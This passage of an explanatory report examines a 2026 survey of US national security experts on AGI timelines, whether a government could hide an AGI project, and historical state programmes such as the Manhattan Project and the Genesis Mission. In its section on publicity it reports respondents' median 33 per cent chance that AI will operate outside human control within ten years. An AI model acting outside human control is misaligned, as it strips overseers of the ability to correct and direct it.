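The range could be slightly wider, because the researchers calculated each percentage from the valid answers to that question, and their appendix doesn't give the number of valid answers on AGI. Open-ended questions were optional, and the request for dates may have been one. If only 90 people answered, 80 per cent would be 72 people, and the range would run from 21 to 95 per cent. Anyone who thought AGI a meaningless idea had a good reason to skip the question. If they did, the remaining answers would look more confident than the whole group was.

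The calculation also covers only the people IST invited, so it can't be applied to the much larger national security workforce, most of whom never had a chance to answer. In a foreword, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan wrote that the sample size was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". But a larger sample only reduces random error. It doesn't correct for bias in who was invited.

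Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call their respondents a "convenience sample" and warn that it probably contains too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. Such people may well expect AGI sooner than their colleagues do, so the share of the whole workforce that expects it by 2035 is probably below 80 per cent. The largest group of respondents, 38 per cent, wanted a balance between speed and safety in AI development, and a majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent.

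### What respondents said about readiness

Thirty-nine per cent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI, and 39 per cent were sceptical. Only 5 per cent were very confident.

In written comments, some respondents said that nobody had a process for acting on a warning. One saw "little to no legal frameworks or guidelines for use". The detailed findings suggest that only a fairly small group raised the lack of a process, although the report's summary describes respondents as clear that none exists. The closed questions better support a more general worry. When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 per cent chose the speed of the response and 48 per cent chose laws and regulation.

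Others complained that, after years of underinvestment, the government cannot test AI systems independently or reliably measure what frontier models can do. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, treated this as one of the main findings because it means officials can't verify what AI companies tell them. It also affects the forecasts, because officials who can't measure AI progress themselves have to rely on the companies for much of their sense of it, as several of the former officials did.

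One respondent complained that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI", and another described its attitude as "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." These remarks would be surprising if the government were busily preparing in secret. Many respondents had held posts where they would probably have heard of a broad effort to prepare, though not necessarily of a small classified one.

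Respondents to a separate survey were even more pessimistic. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that only 5 per cent of its foreign policy experts expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI by 2035. More than 70 per cent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

A minority of IST's respondents rejected AGI as a basis for policy. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and another thought the armed forces could adopt better AI without deciding how likely AGI was. Some suspected companies of changing the definitions to attract investment. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants at the Capitol roundtable had proposed that officials instead watch for specific abilities, such as automating much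 of research and development or working alone for long periods.

When asked what kind of AI developers should prioritise, only 10 per cent of respondents chose systems that were both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the combination closest to AGI.

### Where the publicity went beyond the results

The survey's best-publicised result was that the median respondent saw a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. The Institute for Security and Technology reported this as "33% expected that scenario to occur", which confuses the median probability with the share of respondents who expected the scenario. Mauro records that at the launch the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, went further and said respondents were "very confident" that it would happen, although the median respondent thought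 it probably would not.

The press release also said that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority was 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 people, which is under a third of the full sample.

News coverage introduced a smaller error. DiMolfetta's article was summarised as saying that nearly half of respondents had served in the Defense Department. The actual figure is 47 per cent of respondents with government experience, or about 41 per cent of all respondents.

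### How 2032 compares with public forecasts

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that their respondents' dates were close to those of professional forecasters. They cited a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and a question about "weakly general" AI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. A more demanding Metaculus question, which includes general robotic abilities in its definition of AGI, gives a similar date. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2033 under that definition at 50 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

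Another panel gave a much later median date of 2050, which Lee compared with the prediction "AGI 2027". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May and overlapped with IST's. Two of the IST report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, but their comparison with professional forecasters doesn't mention the panel's result. The panel's stricter definition may explain much of the gap, but the claim of agreement depends on which forecasters one picks.

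The most recent of these forecasts is far earlier than 2032. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They are part of the AI Futures Project, whose model IST had cited as close to its own results.

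| Forecast | When made | What it covers | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April to July 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AGI under four conditions, with robotics included | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April to May 2026 | AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050 |
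| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |

Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier mainly because of a report by the research group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. Less than three months before, even the team's forecaster with the shortest timelines had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. Lifland's team published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, so other forecasters may change their dates much less.

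Even so, the 2032 forecast is probably out of date. IST closed the survey in July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and before METR's estimate. Several respondents had already written that their forecasts had shortened in recent months, and many would probably give an earlier year now if they followed the news that autumn.

### Why this is not an official timeline

The 2032 median summarizes respondents' individual forecasts, not any agency's official position. A department can employ many people who expect AGI by 2032 and still write a ten-year budget that doesn't assume it. The survey doesn't show whether any respondent had put a forecast into an official plan.

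The answers still matter to the claim that the government "knows". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe their respondents as people who write threat assessments and sit on working groups across agencies. If these people expect AGI in the early 2030s, that can influence which dangers they report and which projects they support, even without an official forecast. The survey makes it hard to argue that only AI companies and a few former White House staff believe AGI is fairly near.

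But the survey gives no sign that officials have better information than the public, as "knows" suggests. The median was within a year of a public forecast, which one would expect if respondents were reading the same news as everyone else, or if a secret government assessment happened to agree with the public forecasts. IST has invited researchers to propose further analysis of its data, so someone could check whether the 20 or so respondents with intelligence experience gave different dates from the rest. With so few people, only a large difference would mean much, but this would test for inside knowledge more directly than the overall median does.

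## Whether a government could hide an AGI project

A government could probably hide one large training run. Hiding a whole AGI project would be much harder, because the project would also need many experiments, hundreds of skilled people and a steady supply of new chips. Each leaves traces that outsiders can look for without relying on anyone's word. That matters because Buchanan and Sullivan left office in January 2025 and can't vouch for what has happened since.

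### What a project would need

| Need | Possible traces | Easiest cover |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales figures, export licences, customs records | A cloud company that already buys them in bulk |
| Electricity | Applications for a grid connection, new substations and power lines | A site beside a large industrial user |
| Buildings | Planning permits, cooling equipment and generators in satellite images | A converted factory or an existing data centre |
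| Researchers | Departures from AI companies, papers that stop appearing | Staff who stay on their employers' payrolls |
| Money | Budget requests, contracts, audits | The classified budget |

A government can't secretly make its own frontier AI chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that a hidden factory for them is not feasible today, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all advanced processors. It is harder to track who buys the chips, but Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

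Smuggling shows how many AI chips can be diverted. Epoch AI estimates that chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The estimate comes from indictments and press investigations, so the smuggling did leave evidence, but the evidence is so incomplete that the high end of the range is more than five times the low end.

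The US government wouldn't need to smuggle chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they think even classified programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. But sales records name the chips' owner, who may not be the user. If a spy agency rents chips from Amazon, a public count will list them as Amazon's.

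Large gaps in the public figures can also have ordinary explanations. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the 1,882 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second) of AI computing power that China's industry ministry reported with the far smaller Chinese total on the Top500 list of supercomputers. The ministry published the larger figure itself, and the "dark" computing power is mostly just missing from the Top500 list. If the ministry counted the 16-bit operations common in AI, 1,882 exaflops is the output of about 1.9 million H100 chips. That is below the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from demand for AI in the country.

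### How much power one training run takes

A run of 10^26 operations is a useful test, because it is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The sum has five steps:

1. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that 40 per cent of this is useful, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second.
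2. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds.
3. One chip therefore completes about 3.1 × 10^21 useful operations in 90 days.
4. Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives about 32,000 chips.
5. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts.

The last number is the least certain because estimates of the power needed for each H100 vary. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, allow 1.5, and Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, allows about 1.6 including cooling. On these estimates, the run would need between 32 and 52 megawatts.

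Newer chips do more computation per unit of power. The next table repeats the calculation with Parshall's power figures and the same 40 per cent efficiency. Its second and last rows are based on 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but doubles the speed.

| Hardware | Chips for 90 days | Power, with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 32,000 | 52 megawatts |
| H100, 8-bit | 16,000 | 26 megawatts |
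| B200, air-cooled, 16-bit | 14,000 | 33 megawatts |
| GB200, liquid-cooled, 16-bit | 14,000 | 27 megawatts |
| GB200, liquid-cooled, 8-bit | 7,000 | 14 megawatts |

These numbers are small by industry standards. Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre that Epoch AI ranks as the largest known AI site, draws 1,246 megawatts for its computers. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a state-owned centre planned for Yiwu County in Xinjiang, with about 80,500 H100 and H200 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would draw about 113 megawatts, two and a half times as much as the run in the example. Bloomberg reported on the site while it was still a plan, but even a project of that size did not prove that China was building AGI.

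A run of this size could still produce a leading model in 2026. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated the computing power used, so anyone who searches only for very large sites could miss a serious project.

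A patient government could use even less power by training for longer. By Parshall's figures, 2,048 H100s drawing 3.3 megawatts could finish a 10^26 run in about two years. The drawback is that a rival who starts later, with better chips and methods, may finish first. Parshall estimates the longest run worth starting as

1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware value + growth rate of algorithms + growth rate of spending).

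At recent rates, this comes to about four and a half months, and it rises to two years only under a treaty that slows everyone down. A run of four and a half months would need about 9 megawatts with the most efficient setup in the table.

### Why the rest of the project is harder to hide

Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. At the efficiency assumed above, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in two days. Companies build data centers this large because they also need to serve customers, train larger models and test ideas, most of which fail. A secret laboratory would have no customers, but it would still have to run experiments, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

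The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. A supplement, "Covert AI Projects", considers what happens if someone breaks the agreement by running a secret project. In the scenario, the covert project has computing power equivalent to about 500,000 H100 chips, or a quarter of one per cent of the world's total of about 200 million. It takes more than a decade to reach superintelligence, mainly because it has so little computing power for research. The team thinks other countries would very probably detect a project of that size, but is less sure of this than that the project would be slow.

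That estimate depends on the treaty in the scenario, under which a cheater has to divert chips from a system that tracks them while other governments watch for cheating. No such system exists in 2026, but a secret project today would have to keep up with companies that nobody is holding back.

A government could avoid most of the experiments by taking a company's finished model and training it further. It would need far fewer people and chips, but it would start level with the company and fall behind whenever the company improved its model. To get ahead and stay ahead, it would have to do its own research.

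A government AGI project would need researchers whom others in the field already know. If 200 leading researchers left their companies within a few months for undisclosed jobs near Washington, colleagues and recruiters would notice long before the project produced a model. Hiring them gradually would attract less attention, as would letting them keep their jobs and do classified work part-time. There is no public count of such part-time arrangements.

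The machines also need people to maintain them. Teague and colleagues report that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A cluster with twice as many chips would probably fail about twice as often. Technicians have to reseat cables and replace parts by hand, so even a well-hidden site would have staff who come and go.

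The data centre may take longer to prepare than any other part of the project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a government-backed effort would require, was partly a response to calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. It recommends a new data centre with security designed in from the start, and warns that essential infrastructure takes years to deliver. A government that followed this advice would have to begin construction years before it had anything to protect. One in a hurry could take over an existing site within months, but the site would be less secure against spies.

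### How well outsiders can find a hidden site

Satellites are the best tool for finding large sites. AI data centres have rows of cooling equipment, backup generators and usually a substation, according to Epoch AI. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch's staff estimate a site's power by counting its cooling fans, measuring their diameter and feeding the results into a model. The true cooling capacity may be twice or half the model's estimate.

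Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres can be detected reliably only above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. In a test, one program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above that size but missed four smaller ones, of between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Smaller sites are harder to recognise because a 1-megawatt site can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, whereas a 10-megawatt site usually has large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. This limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

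By that standard, outsiders would detect a 45-megawatt site but might miss a 9-megawatt one. But the test used data centres that nobody had tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the owner is hiding the site, outsiders can't rule out even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger number would be difficult. The 32,000 chips in the example fall inside that range.

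Seeing a data centre also doesn't reveal what it is for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that satellites will struggle to tell AI sites from other data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, though it probably leaves some out. A government that wanted to hide an AGI laboratory in one of them could present it as an ordinary data centre and leave the building in plain view.

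Exotic sites are unattractive places to hide an AGI project. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100s under the sea. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites would probably not detect the heat from the 75 to 100 capsules once they were in place. But perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and outsiders can track them. Repairs would bring more ships. An ordinary industrial building would be much easier to hide, because lorries and technicians outside it look normal.

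A converted factory can still attract attention. Gardizy's *How Elon Musk's Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals* describes a small plane flying repeatedly over a former appliance factory in Memphis that xAI had turned into a data centre, while passengers photographed the building. If they hadn't already known where to look, the change of use might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### What a 95 per cent chance of detection means

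A government might instead divide the computers among many small sites. Parshall calculates how many surprise inspections it would take to find at least one of them. The smallest sites in the study have 16 H100s and draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. If the hidden chips can account for no more than a fifth of a site's power use, only about 235,000 commercial and industrial sites in the United States use enough power to hide that much.

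Suppose 131 of those sites contain chips. One random visit has a chance of 131 in 235,000 of finding some, and the chance that n visits all miss is roughly

(1 − 131 ÷ 235,000)^n.

This falls to 5 per cent after about 5,400 visits, or about 2,700 a year over two years, which is close to Parshall's more exact result. The last column below is for a search that also has to cover small groups of chips hidden in much larger premises.

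| Size of the run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year for 95 per cent detection | Inspections a year, harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 operations | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 operations | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

Larger runs are easier to detect because they need more sites. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of these inspection totals are feasible for a government. Power companies have also found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings at different points on its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The company cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

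The calculation assumes that every inspector recognises hidden chips, that the sites use the public grid, and that a run lasts up to two years. It also assumes that the authorities want to find the chips. Parshall considers a private group hiding from a government that has honest power records and the right to enter buildings. A government hiding its own project could tell the power company to withhold its records and the inspectors not to inspect. That would leave journalists and foreign satellites, and neither can check inside thousands of buildings at random. The 95 per cent figure therefore can't be used to estimate the chance that the American public would discover an American project.

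Several kinds of evidence together are stronger than any one of them. If chips, power, buildings, staff and money each had a 70 per cent chance of escaping notice, the chance that all five would escape is 0.7^5, or 17 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the five are independent, which they wouldn't be. For example, a contract with a large cloud company could hide the chips, power and buildings at once. Counting those three as one would raise the chance of secrecy to 0.7^3, or 34 per cent.

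### What secret budgets and records requests reveal

Each year the US government publishes one total for spending on national intelligence programmes and another for military ones, but not how much went to each agency or project. For fiscal year 2024 the totals were $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion. Some secret military programmes fall outside both totals, and only a few members of Congress may know what they are for.

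These budgets have room for a large training run. Even at a deliberately high price of $100,000 for each installed chip, 32,000 chips would cost $3.2 billion, or 3 per cent of the two totals combined. Matching the largest companies would take far more of the money. At the same price, a million chips would cost $100 billion, nearly the whole of both budgets.

Secret requests can also leak before the money is spent. In May 2026, current and former officials told the New York Times that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies (*White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Congress had not yet approved the money, and the administration was moving another $800 million from other uses to buy computing power sooner.

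The officials' explanation counts against a secret frontier laboratory. They said the CIA, the NSA and other agencies couldn't test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because they lacked the right chips. Agencies with their own frontier laboratory would be less likely to have this problem, and the explanation suggests that the government was trying to catch up with its suppliers' products. It doesn't rule out a secret laboratory, because a sealed-off programme might not share its chips, and $9 billion could pay for training models as well as using them.

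Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to ask a federal agency for records. The act doesn't cover Congress, the courts, the president's closest advisers or private companies. Agencies may withhold classified records, companies' trade secrets and much of their own internal advice. They may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, when either answer would give away a secret. An agency could give that reply to a question about an AGI laboratory whether or not it had one, so the reply wouldn't be evidence either way.

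Records requests work better for material related to a secret than for the secret itself. Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages on the framework for testing models, a policy whose existence officials had already admitted. For a hidden data centre, local records may be more promising: building permits, air-quality permits for diesel generators, and letters between a power company and a state regulator. The officials who handle these often don't know what the building is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking suppliers' public statements and private documents, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides AI chips.

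### The papers that stopped appearing

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that leading American physicists were secretly working on a bomb because they had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Two years earlier he had helped to discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. While serving as an air force lieutenant, he went to a library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and no new fission papers from the Americans, who had previously published many. That April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

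Flyorov was right, but the gap in publications was not conclusive. Many American physicists had moved to other war work, such as radar, and would have published less anyway. The silence was telling because it covered a whole subject that had been the most exciting in physics. Some of it was deliberate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard had pressed colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited success at first. Soviet intelligence had better evidence than Flyorov's, because its spies in Britain had already sent reports on the bomb.

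Missing publications are evidence of government secrecy only if the researchers would normally publish. Frontier developers already keep many of their training methods secret for commercial reasons, so a missing paper from one of them is almost no evidence. A sudden change would be more informative. If university researchers in one part of AI all stopped publishing within a few months, or if a Chinese company that had always released its models kept buying chips but released nothing more, it would be reasonable to ask why, though the reason might still be commercial.

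A drop in published research can quickly stop being a useful sign of a secret AGI project, as in cryptography. If Anthropic and OpenAI published fewer papers on code-breaking after the NSA's reported request for a pause, the request would be the obvious cause. A reader who didn't know about it might mistake the drop for the start of an AGI project.

A project hidden from the public may also still be known to rivals. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even under security as tight as at Los Alamos. Current data centres are probably easier targets. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The Chinese government might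 therefore learn of an American project years before the American public did.

### A state laboratory or access to a company's models

A government can get AI that the public has never seen without building its own laboratory, by asking a company for early use of an unreleased model. The company has already bought the chips, built the data centre and hired the researchers, all of which have an obvious commercial purpose. The government adds a contract, some people with security clearances and perhaps a copy of the model on a classified network.

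Some arrangements of this kind are known. By May 2026 the NSA was using Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model that the company had shared with only a few agencies and businesses. The NSA and Anthropic were completing a classified contract that would bar the use of the model on Americans' data. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to keep using the model even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The public learned of this from officials who talked to reporters, and satellite images could not have revealed it.

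Access can also include information about models that don't exist yet. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes agreements under which AI companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" from the next frontier models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, doubted that the companies had such foresight. Even if she is right, officials with these contracts may hear what the companies expect to build months before anyone else.

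Government access to a company's models could become hard to distinguish from a state project. A government might pay a company to train a special model, choose its purpose and forbid its release. That would be close to a national AGI project, but from outside it would look like the company's ordinary work in a data centre. The large traces that make a separate laboratory hard to hide would all have an innocent explanation, so discovery would depend on a leaked contract or a willing source who had worked on the model.

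## How present efforts compare with the Manhattan Project and other state programmes

The US government likens its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. President Trump created the mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, and its stated aims do not include AGI. By late 2026, federal agencies had promised it a little over $5 billion. The government would have to spend about $125 billion a year to match the share of national income that the Manhattan Project took in its most expensive year. American companies are investing several times that amount in AI, but the government neither pays for most of this investment nor directs it.

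The table compares six efforts. The shares of national income are peak-year figures for the first two, yearly averages for the two computing programmes, and rough 2026 estimates for the other two.

| Effort | Who directed it | Who paid | Share of national income | Goal | Deadline | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, from 1942 | US Army | US government | 0.4% | Exact: a working atomic bomb | No fixed date, but before Germany | Secret, even from most of Congress |
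| Apollo, from 1961 | NASA | US government | 0.4% | Exact: land a man on the moon and bring him back | End of the 1960s | Public |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Japan's trade ministry | Japanese government | 0.001% | Computers that reason | Ten years | Public |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | The Pentagon's research agency | US government | 0.002% | Machine intelligence, with three military trials | Ten years | Mostly public |
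| Genesis Mission, from 2025 | Energy Department | Federal agencies, with help from companies | Under 0.02% | Double scientific productivity | Ten years | Mostly public |
| Three large AI investors, 2026 | Company executives | Shareholders, lenders and customers | 1.6% | Products, and AGI without an agreed definition | None | Trade secrets |

### The slow start of the Manhattan Project

American work on an atomic bomb stayed small for more than two years after the first warning. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped to write. In it, Einstein warned that uranium might make enormously powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee, whose first grant was $6,000 for experiments.

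A technical estimate did much to change this. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was possible, estimated how much uranium it would need, and thought the first could be ready by the end of 1943. Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's wartime research office, took the findings to the president that October, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt approved the army's takeover of the project in June 1942, and Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge in September. His team tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945.

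The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. At its peak in 1944 it employed roughly 125,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts its cost at 0.4 per cent of GDP. That fits 1944, when the project spent a little under $1 billion and US GDP was about $225 billion, but the average over the whole project was lower.

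The War Department hid the Manhattan Project's money from Congress in ordinary army accounts. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in the war effort, asked about the unexplained factories but stopped when the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to. By early 1944 the sums had grown too large to hide from everyone, and Stimson told three leaders of the House and later a few senators. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

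In 1940, the visible American preparations for a bomb amounted to a committee with almost no money. The Pentagon's AI futures committee also has almost no money, but this doesn't mean that a crash programme will follow, because most such committees lead to nothing. By late 1942, there was much stronger evidence of a bomb programme. One officer was in charge, with first claim on scarce materials, and the army was buying land for factories that made sense only if a bomb could work.

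The Manhattan Project's scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but in late 1944 an American intelligence mission found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near one. The project continued because it was already far along and the bomb would be useful against Japan. A huge government programme therefore shows that leaders fear a rival, whether or not that rival is racing.

### Apollo's public date

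Apollo shows that a national project can be enormous without being secret. On 25 May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the moon "before this decade is out" and bringing him back safely. Two astronauts landed on 20 July 1969. The programme cost about $25 billion and at its peak employed around 400,000 people, mostly through contractors.

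Kennedy had reason to make the moon programme public, because he wanted the landing to impress the world. Hatz's review of research comparing AI with nuclear technology cites a study which found that prestige drove much of the space race and could also drive much of the competition between the United States and China in AI. A government that wanted AGI partly for prestige might likewise announce its project at the start.

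Kennedy's date for a moon landing was a target, and funding from Congress helped to meet it. If a president promised AGI by 2030, the date would be good evidence of ambition but much weaker evidence of when AGI would arrive. Kennedy also had the advantage of knowing what would count as success and of working with well-understood basic physics.

### Two AI programmes that missed their goals

Governments have tried before to build machines that think. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason with knowledge as well as calculate. The planners wanted machines that could draw at least 100 million logical conclusions a second. For example, a machine told that all birds lay eggs and that robins are birds would conclude that robins lay eggs. The planners also hoped people could talk to the computers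 in ordinary language and use them to translate.

The ministry spent about 54 billion yen (some $400 million at the time) and borrowed researchers from Japan's big electronics companies. By 1992 the team had built fast experimental machines for logical reasoning, but nothing that could converse or translate as planned. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted specialised ones. The ministry offered the software to anyone for free.

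The US Strategic Computing Initiative began in 1983, partly in response to Japan. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, planned to spend about $1 billion over ten years on chips, software and machine intelligence. It chose three trials: a self-driving cross-country vehicle, a computerised assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage naval battles. The vehicle could eventually follow roads at modest speeds but struggled elsewhere, and the agency cut its funding in the late 1980s. The initiative helped advance parallel computing and speech recognition but ended without producing machine intelligence.

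In 1983 two of the world's richest governments were funding programmes that aimed to achieve machine intelligence within ten years. Anyone who inferred from this spending that governments knew it was coming would have been wrong by decades. Japan's public plan, which later fell short, also helped persuade Americans to start their own, much as American officials now cite Chinese ambitions.

The two failures are a poor guide to whether AGI will arrive this time. Both programmes relied heavily on hand-written rules, whereas current models learn from data and already do much of what the Japanese planners wanted. Both were also cheap, and a government that spends 0.002 per cent of national income on an idea may think it only slightly likely to work. Experts have also been too pessimistic, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading physicist, dismissed atomic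 power as "moonshine". Szilard read this the next day and began to think of a nuclear chain reaction.

### What the Genesis Mission has to do

The mission's founding order, in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), gives the secretary of energy the job of building a shared computing platform for science. It is to combine the supercomputers of the national laboratories, cloud computing, the government's large collections of scientific data, and AI models for particular sciences. AI agents would propose and test hypotheses, in some cases by directing robotic laboratories. Trump set deadlines that ran from 24 November 2025:

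- 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems that the mission might help to solve, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and chips
- 90 days to find out what computing resources were available
- 120 days to choose the first data and models, and to plan how to add more
- 240 days to review the government's robotic laboratories and factories
- 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one problem, if there was money for it
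- one year for a first progress report to the president, which the Energy Department does not have to publish

As with the Pentagon committee's April deadline, none of these dates is a forecast of AGI.

### What it had received and delivered after a year

By November 2026 the Energy Department had unveiled the platform and chosen 297 research projects. It announced the first 278 in July, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Universities led most of these, national laboratories led 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest was a three-year, $60 million project to use AI to build nuclear plants faster and more safely. Twelve larger second-phase awards, worth $159 million in total, followed in October (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance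 Super Intelligence* (2026)). One team will build a computer simulation of a fusion device, another will enlarge a database of RNA structures, and a third will design chips for use in space and other extreme conditions.

Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the Genesis Mission, said in November that it was "limited by funding" (Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). About 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, but Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that this would come from agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation in a year when total federal research funding was due to fall. Much of the $5 billion therefore looks like existing agency money put to a different use. Gil disputed reports that his own office was diverting research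 money to the mission (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Senators then drafted a bill with at most $467.8 million for Genesis work. Gil was going from office to office on Capitol Hill, giving demonstrations. In 1944, by contrast, the army could spend about a billion dollars on a bomb that most members of Congress had never heard of.

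### Why officials mention the Manhattan Project

Trump's order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". This is partly because the Energy Department, which has to do the work, and several of its national laboratories grew out of the bomb project, so the comparison also flatters the department.

Members of the administration compared Genesis in scale with both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*. The budget doesn't support that comparison, because even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, the spending as a share of national income would be about one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's at its peak.

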